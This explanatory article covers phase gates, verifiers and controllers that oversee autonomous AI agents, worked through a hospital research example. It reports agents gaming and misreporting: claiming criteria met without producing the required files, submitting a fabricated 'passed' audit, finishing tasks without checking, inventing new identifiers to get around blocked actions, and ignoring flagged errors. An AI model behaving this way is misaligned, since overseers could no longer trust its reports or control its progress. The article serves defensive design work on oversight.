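# Independent verification gates between the phases of autonomous AI projects

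## What is a gate between phases, and who takes part in it?

A phase gate is a check between two stages of a project. Work stops there until a person or program that did not do the work has examined and accepted the result. Engineers and product managers have organised human projects this way for decades. Developers now build similar gates around AI agents. In these programs, a language model chooses its own steps, uses tools such as a code editor or a database, and works for hours without a person directing it.

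Such an agent builds each stage on the output of the one before, so an early mistake carries into later stages. The agent may have no reason to look at it again. A gate prompts a review while the mistake is still easy to fix.

### The parts of a gate

A *phase* is a stage of a project, such as planning, building or testing, with its own goal and output. A *gate* is a check at the end of a phase, and the next phase cannot start until the work passes it. To pass, the work must meet the *exit criteria*, conditions that the project's owners set before anyone judges the work. They set them first because criteria written afterwards can easily describe whatever the agent happened to produce.

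The *gated agent* is the AI agent that does the work and whose progress the gate can stop. The *verifier* judges whether the work meets the exit criteria; it can be a test program, another model or a person. A verifier can make a *false pass*, which accepts defective work, or a *false refusal*, which rejects work that meets the criteria. The *controller*, which is software outside the agent, records the verdicts and is the only participant that can start the next phase. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, uses "harness" for all the software around a model that orders its steps, validates its outputs and handles its failures. The controller is one part of that harness.

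Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, sets out a complete example, a method for AI-assisted software development with eight phases. Each phase has entry criteria, an expected product and an exit gate. Where a gate has several verifiers, its verdict is their conjunction:

G = V₁ ∧ V₂ ∧ … ∧ Vₙ

A single refusal is therefore enough to send the work back, together with the verifier's reasons. A program decides alone only at the gate after coding, where it checks that the code compiles and follows the style rules. A person gives or shares the verdict at the other seven gates. The gate after the design critique requires only that the critique be complete, and it lets known critical defects through because the next phase exists to repair them. Moreira ran no project without the method, and so claims only that it can be applied, not that it improves results.

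### A research project in five phases

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a new statistical method is better than its doctors' current simple risk score at predicting which patients will return within 30 days. It gives the question and its admission records to an agent, which works through five phases.

| Phase | What it hands to the next | One possible exit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The question, the method of comparison and the improvement that would count as a success | The plan names a single main measure |
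| Data preparation | One set of records for fitting the new method and another for testing both methods | No patient appears in both sets |
| Experiment | Predictions from both methods on the test set, with code and logs | A second run gives the same predictions |
| Analysis | The difference between the methods, its margin of error and a conclusion | A fresh calculation gives the same figures |
| Report | A document on which the hospital group can act | Every figure in the text matches the analysis |

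Suppose the agent makes an error while preparing the data. Many patients have several admissions in the file, but the agent splits it by admission instead of by patient, so some people end up in both the training and test sets. The new method is flexible enough to learn the peculiarities of individual patients, so it predicts better for these people than it would for patients it was not trained on. The old score uses a few fixed variables and gains nothing from the overlap, so the comparison is biased towards the new method.

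Every later phase can do its job properly and still carry the error forward. A second run of the experiment gives the same predictions, because both runs use the same contaminated sets. The analysis correctly finds a difference in these data, perhaps with a narrow margin of error, and the report copies the figures accurately. The last three gates in the table would all pass the work. At the data gate, a few lines of code that compare patient numbers would catch the error, and the agent would repeat one phase. If the error were found after the report, the agent would have to repeat four phases, and the hospital group might already have bought the new method.

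*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building verification into AI agents, describes the same danger in long tasks with many interdependent parts, where one unchecked intermediate result contaminates everything after it. This danger is a motive for the design, but the pilot used short question-answering tasks, so it did not measure how errors spread through a long project.

### Stopping, advising and watching

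A reviewer may correctly note that the same patients appear in both sets of hospital data, but the review is only advice if the agent can start the experiment anyway. Afoud and Wu therefore make authority a condition of verification, meaning that the controller enforces the verdict and the agent cannot treat it as a suggestion. They also require that the verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the work.

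Unlike a gate, a monitor watches the agent's actions as they happen and may raise an alarm, but the project continues while someone decides what the alarm means. Monitoring can work better against sudden harm in the middle of a phase, such as an agent deleting files, because a gate at the end of the phase would catch it too late, but it gives no assurance that the finished dataset is right.

A cap on steps or spending has the opposite defect, since it stops the agent without judging the work. A phase gate must be able to do both. Afoud and Wu call a loop control such as a cap a "guard" and warn that people easily confuse it with verification. They also use "gate" more narrowly than most, for a check written as ordinary program logic, and "judge" for a model that answers a question about the work. Both are verifiers under the definitions above.

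Human organisations often manage with a weaker gate. Moreira describes the gate in human work as a social convention, which the people under it can waive, hurry or declare satisfied. But a person who skips a sign-off may have to answer for it later. An agent has no career to protect, and a written instruction to wait for approval is only more text for the model to process. Moreira's design therefore gives software outside the model the power to move the project to the next phase, and "the agent may request advancement, not grant it".

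### Where the idea comes from

The word "gate" comes from product development. Robert Cooper, a Canadian management researcher, popularised the stage-gate process in the 1980s. A company divides the route from idea to launch into stages, and senior managers meet at the end of each. They compare the results with set criteria and then fund the next stage, end the project, put it on hold or send it back. Much of their concern is commercial, so they can reject a sound prototype because the market has changed. A gate for an AI agent is mostly a check on whether the work is right. Moreira counts staged approval, code review and quality sign-off among the practices that long predate language models.

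The V-model in software engineering pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Engineers draw the design stages down the left arm of a V and the matching tests up the right, with requirements and acceptance tests at the top, architecture and integration tests in the middle, and detailed design and unit tests at the bottom. Afoud and Wu apply this pairing to agents because it helps with diagnosis. Each verifier compares the work with one level of specification, so a refusal shows the level where the fault arose. They have built the top and bottom pairs so far and only specified the middle one. In the hospital project, the data gate would compare the finished sets with the plan's rule for dividing patients. Without that rule, the verifier would have nothing to compare them with, which is a good reason to put a gate after the plan as well.

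The third ancestor is independent verification and validation, or IV&V, a practice common in defence and space software. A US National Academies committee studying Space Shuttle software explained the two terms in *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. Verification establishes that the software matches its specification, and validation establishes that the system meets its operational goals. If the hospital data matched the plan perfectly but the plan addressed the wrong question, only validation could catch the fault.

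IEEE, the engineers' professional body, maintains the main standard on the subject, IEEE 1012. It approved the first edition in September 1986 (IEEE, 1986), which the US government adopted for federal use, and published the current edition in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). An explanatory annex to the 2004 edition defines independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005).

*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler, they test it first, because an error in the tool can hide an error in the software. *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation does the checking. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and sends its findings to management without needing the developers' approval. *Financial independence* means that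 the developers do not control the checking budget, so they cannot prevent an inconvenient test by withholding funding.

A project can have one kind of independence and lack another. At the time of the committee's study, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. It was not financially independent, because the programme provided part of its funding for this work. The US Navy had greater separation on its Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it. However, the US Air Force told the committee that the farther a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them.

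IEEE wrote for organisations of people, but the three parameters apply fairly well to agents. A verifier has technical independence to the extent that it does not share the gated agent's model, tools and working notes. It has managerial independence if the agent cannot choose which files the verifier sees or when it runs. It has financial independence if the agent cannot use up the computing time set aside for the check.

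An independent reviewer does not necessarily have the power to stop a project. In its software engineering handbook, NASA describes the product of independent verification and validation (IV&V) as conclusions that inform the project team and other stakeholders, who then make the decisions. The managers at a stage-gate meeting can veto a project, but they may well have sponsored it. A gate for an AI agent needs reviewers who are independent of the project and can also stop it.

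### Why long autonomous runs raise the stakes

When an agent works for ten minutes at a time, the person who reads its answer is the gate. As tasks get longer, more phases end without a person reading the work. The best-known measure of this growth in task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, so the agent's own running time can be quite different.

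METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

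Developers report lower numbers for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a self-reported study of November 18, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate.

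The volume of work matters as much as its length. By OpenAI's count, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company defines an agent's working day as eight hours of continuous work. That makes about 46 hours of agent work per researcher per day, much of it in parallel, since two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Nobody can read all of that closely, and a quick look is not enough. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, an account of the same study, notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

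People still lead most of this research, again by the company's own account. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while people set the priorities. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights.

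There is dispute over how far the METR figures apply to real projects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what agents can do in messy research. He points out that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the case for gates weakens little, because agents that fail more often on long assignments leave more errors for a verifier to catch.

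METR's own update suggests that errors in planning will be hard to catch. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is much more like the planning phase of the hospital project than like dividing a file of patients. A short program can check the division, but a verifier needs some of the judgement that the models lacked to tell whether the planned question is worth answering.

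## How does a gate stop an agent whose work has failed?

When a verifier finds the same patients in both of the hospital's datasets, the project stops only if the software that starts the phases refuses to start the experiment. Warning the agent instead is unreliable. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports tests of seven open models on tasks in which a tool could return a wrong count without an error message. When a check flagged the count but left the decision to the agent, the agent reported the count anyway in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

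A gate needs evidence that can reveal the error as well as a controller that acts on it. With no check, 74.0% of the runs with a faulty count ended in a wrong answer. Adding a judging model that had no separate evidence about the count lowered this only slightly, to 71.7% when the model could only advise and 70.8% when the software blocked based on the model's verdict.

### The steps of a gated transition

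Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, a preprint of November 3, give the controller's procedure line by line. Before any work begins, the controller creates a file that holds the current phase, the gates already passed and the number of reruns. It then takes each phase through these steps:

1. **Preparation.** The controller starts a new agent with the instructions for this phase only and with only the tools on the phase's list.
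2. **Request.** The agent works, saves its output files and writes down what it claims to have finished.
3. **Evidence and verdict.** The verifier compares the files on disk with the exit criteria.
4. **Advance.** After a pass, the controller changes the recorded phase and saves the record at once. If the run crashes, it can resume without repeating gates that the work has already passed.
5. **Retry.** After a refusal, the controller adds the list of missing items to the instructions, counts one more rerun and runs the phase again.
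6. **Stop.** If the phase still fails after R reruns, the controller ends the whole run and issues a report on the gate that refused it.

A limit of R reruns allows R + 1 attempts, because the original run does not count as a rerun.

The design depends on keeping two records of progress. The agent writes the *claimed state*, its own account of its work. Only the controller can write the *authoritative state*, which determines the phase that runs next. If the agent writes "data preparation complete", only the claimed state changes, and the experiment does not start until the verifier has found files that confirm the claim. Some systems keep only the claimed state. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the documentation of an agent harness DeepSeek published in August 2026 openly states that a task ends when the worker declares it finished, and that no independent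 evaluator checks it.

The tool lists prevent a different failure, in which the agent skips ahead. During data preparation the hospital's agent would have no tool for fitting a model, so it could not begin the experiment even if it wrote that it was doing so. Huang and colleagues insist that the software must withhold the tools, because the model could overlook a sentence in the prompt that forbids their use. The restriction is weaker if the permitted tools are broad. An agent with an unrestricted command line in one phase can probably do the work of the other phases too.

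Other designs enforce phase order with simple conditions on the record. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), a phase cannot start until the record shows an end time for the previous one, and a phase in which agents wrote files cannot end without a clean security scan. Each refusal carries a code that names the broken rule. The log is hash-chained, meaning each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so later changes to the history are visible. Moreira allows moves only to the next phase, or back and forth between critiquing a design and simplifying it.

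A retry should also start from a clean state. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the controller discard the test environment after each verdict. Otherwise, files left over from a failed attempt can make the next one pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the new work.

### One refusal in the hospital project

Suppose the agent has divided the hospital's file by admission, saved a training set and a test set, and claimed that the data phase is complete. The controller runs the verifier, a short program that compares patient ID numbers, and it finds 900 patients in both sets. The controller records attempt 1 as refused, with the reason and the fingerprints of the two files. The authoritative state remains "data preparation", and the agent still cannot use the tools for the experiment.

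The controller then runs the phase again, adding to the instructions that 900 patients appear in both sets and that the plan allows none. This time the agent divides the file by patient. The verifier finds no overlap, the controller records a pass, and the experiment starts with the same files the verifier examined.

If the agent had continued to divide the file by admission, the run would have ended after the last permitted attempt with a message that the data gate had rejected the work because of overlapping patients. A statistician could fix that in an afternoon. If the fault had instead been in the plan, because it required a comparison that the hospital's records could not support, rerunning the data phase would not have helped, and the controller would have needed to send the work back to an earlier phase.

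### Four conditions for a binding check

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu define verification by four conditions. *Externality* requires that the verdict come from outside the agent, and *authority* requires that the controller enforce it. *Pairing* matches each verifier with one level of the specification, partly so that a refusal shows how far back the work must go. *Bounded termination* limits each level to a finite number of refusals. When a level's refusals run out, the agent stops and names the level that failed instead of handing over a weaker answer.

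StateGate satisfies three of the four conditions fairly clearly. It is weaker on pairing, because a refusal always reruns the phase just before the gate. In the hospital project, a fault in the plan discovered at the data gate would use up the wrong phase's reruns.

Bounded termination matters because an agent that cannot make progress often does not report this. It keeps calling tools until its budget runs out, and whoever is waiting gets either a plausible answer or nothing. Afoud and Wu's design returns an answer or a refusal, together with the level of the last rejection and the evidence the verifier examined. A person or another program can then decide whether to correct the data, change the plan or give up. Work that earlier gates accepted remains usable.

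Afoud and Wu tried part of this design in a pilot with 47 runs. They gave five questions, each requiring a chain of four facts, to a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two versions of the agent had no verification, and none of their 20 runs produced an answer. Ten of these runs reached a limit of 12 steps. The other ten had no limit and repeated the same tool call until the model's provider cut them off. The verified version without a separate planning step answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two.

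The contrast is large, but it is weak evidence for gates. The verified versions also had three loop controls, including one that intercepted repeated tool calls. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have prevented the endless repetition. The sample is also small. They report that the second pass over the five questions reproduced the first exactly, so eight correct runs out of ten amount to four correct questions out of five. They also report identical passes for the verified version with a planner, but its reported total of one correct run out of ten is inconsistent with this, because two identical passes must give an even total.

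The pilot also provides little evidence about confident mistakes, because the small model never made one. In informal trials with larger models, the unverified agents did finish, and some gave fluent wrong answers that passed every program-based check. Confident mistakes may be more common in current models than the problem the pilot measured.

### How many retries should a gate allow?

Published designs set low limits on retries. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* allows three automatic repairs per phase before a person takes over. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, describes a system that analyses the strength of engineering parts and allows five before a person takes over. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) sets limits of two to four retries for individual tools. Its controller checks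 the retry count before applying any other rule, so no phase can postpone the stop.

A low limit on review rounds seems to sacrifice little performance. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model reviewed the work of seven coding models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. The coding models solved 56.8% of the tasks without review, 62.7% after one round, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four, so the third and fourth rounds together added half a percentage point. The researchers graded whatever the agent delivered at the end, so the experiment measured the value of another try but not the value of stopping the agent.

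A retry seems to work better when the refusal gives a reason. Zhang and colleagues also tested designs in which the software rejected the agent's completed work and told it to continue, with no reviewer to find the fault. These designs raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 2.1 to 6.0 points and cost 1.60 to 1.76 times as much as the unchecked agent. Designs with a separate reviewer gained 5.9 to 9.5 points at 1.13 to 1.25 times the cost. In one task, the reviewer showed that a search pattern missed any date that came before an internet address, and the agent corrected that fault. The reviewed agent received both a second opinion and a specific fault to repair, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stated reason.

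Some agents use their retries to look for a way around the refusal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions by two open models on a customer-service benchmark. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked an invented identifier, the agent invented another. Each retry also adds a chance that an imperfect verifier will wrongly pass the work.

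A gate can also make the opposite mistake and refuse finished work. Moreira found that agents get stuck when developers make a gate hard to deceive but leave it prone to these false refusals. With a finite limit, the agent at least stops and someone can investigate. Spotify's software developers use a gate of this kind daily. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the agent cannot submit a code change if an automatic check fails, and the user sees an error message. A judging model then compares the change with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, it has vetoed about a quarter, and the agent has corrected its work in half of those, which leaves roughly one session in eight with an unresolved veto. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so some of those vetoes may have been false refusals.

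Limits on single phases are not sufficient if a gate can send work back to an earlier phase. Suppose that every such return restores the full number of attempts. Two phases could then pass the work between them forever, each with attempts to spare. Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a single limit on returns for the whole project. If phase i allows mᵢ attempts and the project allows K returns in total, the number of attempts cannot exceed

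(K + 1)(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

With five phases, three attempts each and two returns, the hospital project would stop after at most 45 attempts, provided that every attempt and check ends. The owners can calculate this limit before they authorise the run. The controller must count the returns from its saved record, because a restart would reset a counter held in memory. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard from their software as a test, it never stopped.

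The maximum is only a backstop. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a loop also stop when further attempts no longer improve the work, the level of risk changes, or a person needs to step in. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, end the run after a set number of attempts without progress. They measure progress by the verifier's evidence rather than the agent's account of its effort.

### What if the verifier breaks?

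A verifier can crash, run out of time or return output that the controller cannot read. The gate *fails closed* if the work then has to wait, and *fails open* if the work goes through.

Developers can easily build a gate that fails open by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The program uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the program allows the action. Five of the six paths through this code allow the action. Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but the first check has already converted the error into an ordinary approval. Across the systems in the study, failing open accounted for 44% of the conflicting verdicts.

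*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that prevents coding agents from sending out confidential data, has the opposite rule. It blocks the message after a timeout (ten seconds by default), a network error or an unclear reply, because a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. The same reasoning usually favours failing closed at a phase gate. Waiting for someone to repair the verifier does not harm the hospital's files, but every phase built on unexamined data may have to be repeated.

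Failing closed is less attractive when waiting is dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, rejects ordinary actions when its checker fails but still permits a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help. A phase controller could make a similar exception, so that an agent could still save its work or shut down a running job when the verifier is broken.

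The controller should also distinguish a broken verifier from failed work, because only failed work justifies a retry. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: pass, reject and *incapacity*, which means that the verifier could not assess the work. If a file is unreadable, the agent may have written it badly, or someone may have damaged the verifier's own reference data. In their design, the person who sets up the gate lists in advance the files that the agent must not change. The gate rejects an unreadable file from the agent, and the agent tries again. If the unreadable file is on the list, the verdict is incapacity and the run stops with an error, because the agent has no permitted way to repair the file.

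Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checking programs reported that they could not judge work that was empty or malformed. An agent that produced a broken file therefore had no chance to correct it, even though the checker had detected the fault. The error also made the checkers look more accurate in tests, because 84 of 233 deliberately damaged samples were counted as "not judged" and left out of the error rate.

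Wilke's gates have a different middle verdict, a conditional pass, which lets the project continue with a warning for the engineer who signs off the result. In a demonstration on a steel bracket, the computed displacement changed by 2.7% between a coarse and a fine model, slightly above the 2% threshold, so the gate gave a conditional pass. This avoids halting the project over a trivial excess, but it also lets later phases build on work that missed its criterion. That weakens the gate unless the owners decide beforehand how large an excess they will tolerate.

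### How good is the evidence for StateGate?

Huang and colleagues tested StateGate on one security audit, in which the agent had to find a hidden flaw that let users bypass a login. They compared it with a single long prompt and with two workflows in LangGraph, a common framework for arranging an agent's steps. One workflow had no gates, and the other had gates between phases but relied on the agent's own report that each phase was complete.

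| Arrangement | Time (minutes) | Program files decompiled | Files analysed | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single long prompt | 34.7 | 6 | 6 | Missed |
| LangGraph without gates | 55.1 | 0 | 0 | Missed |
| LangGraph with gates and self-report | 79.8 | 25,232 | 19 | Missed |
| StateGate | 66.5 | 178 | 178 | Found |

In the third row, the agent produced a very large number of readable files, analysed only 19 of them and still moved on to the next phase, as one would expect from a gate that relies on the agent's own report.

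However, the test is very weak evidence for comparing designs. Huang and colleagues give one figure for each arrangement and do not say how many runs it is based on, which model they used or how many reruns they allowed. If each figure comes from a single run, luck could explain the difference. The task also favours a system built to prevent skipping, because an agent that skips any phase will miss the flaw. StateGate differs from the other gated workflow in its tool lists, separate agents and file checks, and no test removes these one at a time. The claim that StateGate analysed 100% of the files refers only to the 178 it had decompiled itself. The single prompt also scored 100%, on six files, but Huang and colleagues discount that result because of its "tiny denominator". A similar objection could apply to 178 files, since another arrangement produced 25,232.

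Their mathematical claim is more ambitious. They argue that an agent becomes less likely to follow a written instruction as its context, the text it has to process, grows longer. If it follows instruction i with probability qᵢ(C) in a context of length C, and if the instructions are independent, it follows all of them with probability

q₁(C) × q₂(C) × … × qₘ(C)

For m transitions that outside software controls, they replace this with

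(1 − δ)ᵐ

where δ is the probability that a single judgement fails. Context length does not appear in this formula, and they conclude that compliance does not depend on it. They also describe compliance as "identically one", which is true only if δ is exactly zero. With δ = 0.02 and m = 20, the result is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so a third of the runs would fail somewhere.

A further problem is their definition of compliance as the probability that a run completes every required transition. A run can do that only if the agent produces work that the verifier accepts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the gate allows two reruns. The agent then passes a gate with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and passes 20 gates with probability 0.85. If a longer context reduced the success probability of each attempt to 0.6, the probability of passing all 20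 would fall to 0.27, even with a perfect verifier.

The controller would still not let a phase start without a recorded pass, so this part of the claim holds. That guarantees the order of the phases, but not that the project will finish. StateGate may well make finishing more likely by giving each phase a new agent with a short prompt, but that benefit would come from shorter contexts, so it wouldn't show that context length is irrelevant.

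Many requirements never reach the controller. Huang and colleagues move a rule out of the prompt only if a program can check it from saved files, it applies at a boundary between phases, and the program's version keeps its full meaning. Rules that call for judgement, such as whether a compromise is reasonable, stay in the prompt, where a long context may still affect how well the agent follows them.

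### Work that passes and is still wrong

Even when a program can check a rule, passing it may be weak evidence of quality. Huang and colleagues concede that their gates can force an agent to open the source code and write an analysis, but cannot prevent a weak model from misunderstanding the code. Moreira's gate after the design critique requires a table showing which parts of the design the critique covered, but a table with the right structure passes even if its content is wrong.

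Afoud and Wu traced one such failure through four steps. The question was about a navigator who explored the coast of a particular continent. The agent correctly found the birthplace it had to start from, but named the wrong person at the second step and reached James Cook at the third. Every result was a name of the expected type that appeared in the source text, so each passed its check. The error was in how the plan connected the steps, and the pilot had no verifier for those connections.

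In Wilke's demonstration, the system estimated the bracket's dimensions from a photograph and carried the analysis through to a finished report. It estimated that the arms were 125 mm long, but they measured 150 mm. One of its gates checked the computer model against the photograph, but none could check the model against the bracket itself.

After the refusal, the hospital's agent could have made a similarly unhelpful repair by deleting from the test set every patient who also appeared in the training set. No patient would then appear in both, so the work would pass. But the deleted patients would mostly be people with several admissions, the group whose return the hospital wants to predict, and the test set would contain too few of them for a fair comparison. The gate would refuse this repair if a second exit criterion required every admission in the original file to appear in exactly one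 of the two sets.

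## What evidence should a gate accept?

Even a complete list of exit criteria is useless if the gate relies only on the agent's claim that the work meets them. The early gates in IACDM, Moreira's eight-phase development method, relied only on such claims.

### A tick, a file and a recorded event

IACDM has 39 exit criteria. In the first versions of its software, the agent ticked a box for each criterion. The controller blocked the next phase until every required box was ticked, but a tick didn't prove that the agent had met the criterion.

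One criterion concerned the coverage matrix, a table the agent should save after criticising its own design. When Moreira recovered the records of earlier projects, the matrix was almost always missing, yet the agents had marked the criterion as met every time. They had not evaded the gate, because the criterion never required the file to exist. This is an observation rather than a measured rate, because Moreira gives no count and withdrew a wider analysis of the 27 recovered records after finding several faults in the software that produced the records.

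Moreira then added two stricter types of criteria. An *artifact criterion* requires a specific file to exist and contain more than a trivial amount of text. If the file is missing, the controller does not advance and reports the file's path. A pass proves only that there is a document for someone to inspect later.

A *witness criterion* requires an event that a separate process has recorded. For example, the agent can leave the testing phase only if a program that watches test runs has recorded a successful one during that phase. The agent has no tool for writing this record. A pass therefore shows that the tests ran and succeeded, although they may have been poor tests. The program can also miss successful runs, as it did in four of twelve later projects.

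Moreira does not claim that this evidence is impossible to forge. An agent with access to the files could write a document with no substance or edit the controller's record. The stricter criteria only make doing the work the easiest way to pass. *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted engineering, reports a case of invented evidence in which an agent submitted a "passed" audit result for features it had never tested.

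### Checking the work instead of the summary

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) divides evidence into soft and hard. Soft evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning, is reliable only if the agent is honest and accurate. A verifier can check hard evidence without trusting the agent, for example by running the tests again, comparing a database before and after the work, or looking up a citation.

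*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a booking agent that ends by telling the customer it has booked a flight. The outcome, however, is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A verifier that reads only the agent's last message cannot tell whether the agent booked the flight or is mistaken.

Messages from other software can mislead in the same way. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the coding agents behind MewDesign, a commercial design product. A deployment service there once accepted a request to install a new version while the old version was still running. Its reply proved only that it had received the request. The gate now reads the version number from the live system, checks that the system is healthy and tries a function that a customer would use.

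A verifier can open the right file and still rely on the agent's own claim. Suppose the hospital's agent saves a data file with a field that reads "shared patients: 0", and the verifier checks that the field contains zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this *self-attestation*, because the agent being checked supplied the value, however strict the criterion. They found three cases in their own software. In one, a test of an installer used a stand-in for the operating system that accepted every installation, including those that real systems refuse. The hospital can avoid the problem by having the verifier count the shared patient numbers itself.

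### Evidence newer than the last change

Good evidence also goes out of date. If the agent tests its code and then edits it, the test result applies only to the earlier version.

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often coding agents finish without checking their last edit. They analysed 45 sessions of VS Code Copilot's agent mode, recorded on one developer's computer between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and in 224 of these (25.1%) their classifier found no check of any kind after the last edit. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated the rate at 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

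That interval covers only the uncertainty in the classifier, which was audited on two samples of 30 episodes. It doesn't account for how much other developers or agents would differ. An episode counts as "verified" if a check ran after the last edit, even if the check failed, so "verified" does not mean correct. On the other hand, the logs could not include checks that the developer made by hand outside the agent.

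The agent's own to-do lists were even less reliable. Of the 322 items it marked complete after editing files, it marked 186 (57.8%) without checking its work after the edit. When it checked its work, it mostly ran the changed program or looked at the result in a browser. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. A gate that accepted only formal tests would therefore reject much work that the agent had checked in other ways, so the owners need to say beforehand which kinds of check they will accept.

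Pang and colleagues prevent the use of old evidence by attaching each result to an exact version of the code. If H is the identifier of the current version, the gate may pass the work only if

for every required claim q, there is a record e with e.claim = q, e.version = H and e.result = pass

Any edit changes H, which invalidates all earlier records, including human approvals. In one case at MewDesign, an edit arrived after a person had approved the code, and the system rejected both the approval and the old test results. Of the five code changes that reached this gate during the study period, three went on to a test release and two stopped. This shows that the rule can work in a real company, but the study did not compare MewDesign with a company that lacked the rule. *LoopSkill* (2026) applies a similar rule to requests. Each request includes the version of the project record it expects,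 and the controller rejects the request if the record has since changed.

Identifying the checked data by its fingerprint is safer than recording the time of the check, because a file can change while the verifier is reading it. The hospital's controller could copy the two datasets to a location the agent cannot write to, compute their fingerprints, check the copies and start the experiment from them. It should also record the plan's fingerprint, because a later change to the rule for dividing patients would invalidate the old pass even if the datasets stayed the same.

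### What programs, models and people can settle

A deterministic check, such as a compiler, a test or a file count, always gives the same verdict on the same input. Anthropic compares such checks with model judges and human reviewers in a guide to testing agents during development, and a gate can use the same three kinds of verifier.

| Verifier | What it can settle | Main weaknesses | Use in the hospital project |
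|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether work meets an exactly defined condition | Can reject valid work in an unexpected form; misses whatever nobody defined | Do the two sets share a patient? |
| Model judge | Whether open-ended work fits a written description of good work | Can give different verdicts on the same work; people must calibrate it | Does the report claim more than the analysis supports? |
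| Person | Whether the work serves its purpose, and which compromises are acceptable | Slow and expensive; can approve without looking | Would the improvement justify replacing the old score? |

Moreira turns an instruction into a program-based gate only if it concerns form, meaning whether something exists, belongs to a fixed list or refers to something else in the required way. People judge quality. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found that requirements which sound like matters of judgement can usually be reduced to a deterministic check. For example, a program can check that no variable gives away the outcome by comparing the dataset with a list of permitted variables, which a doctor writes when the hospital approves the plan. Someone still has to exercise judgement, but only once and before the agent starts.

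Human review is good evidence only if the person examines the work. In eight of the twelve later IACDM projects, the operator ran and judged the finished software. In three, the operator judged results that the agent had produced. In the remaining project, the operator accepted the work without running it, and four defects were found after the approval. One project cannot establish a rate, but this kind of approval is hardly better evidence than the agent's own approval.

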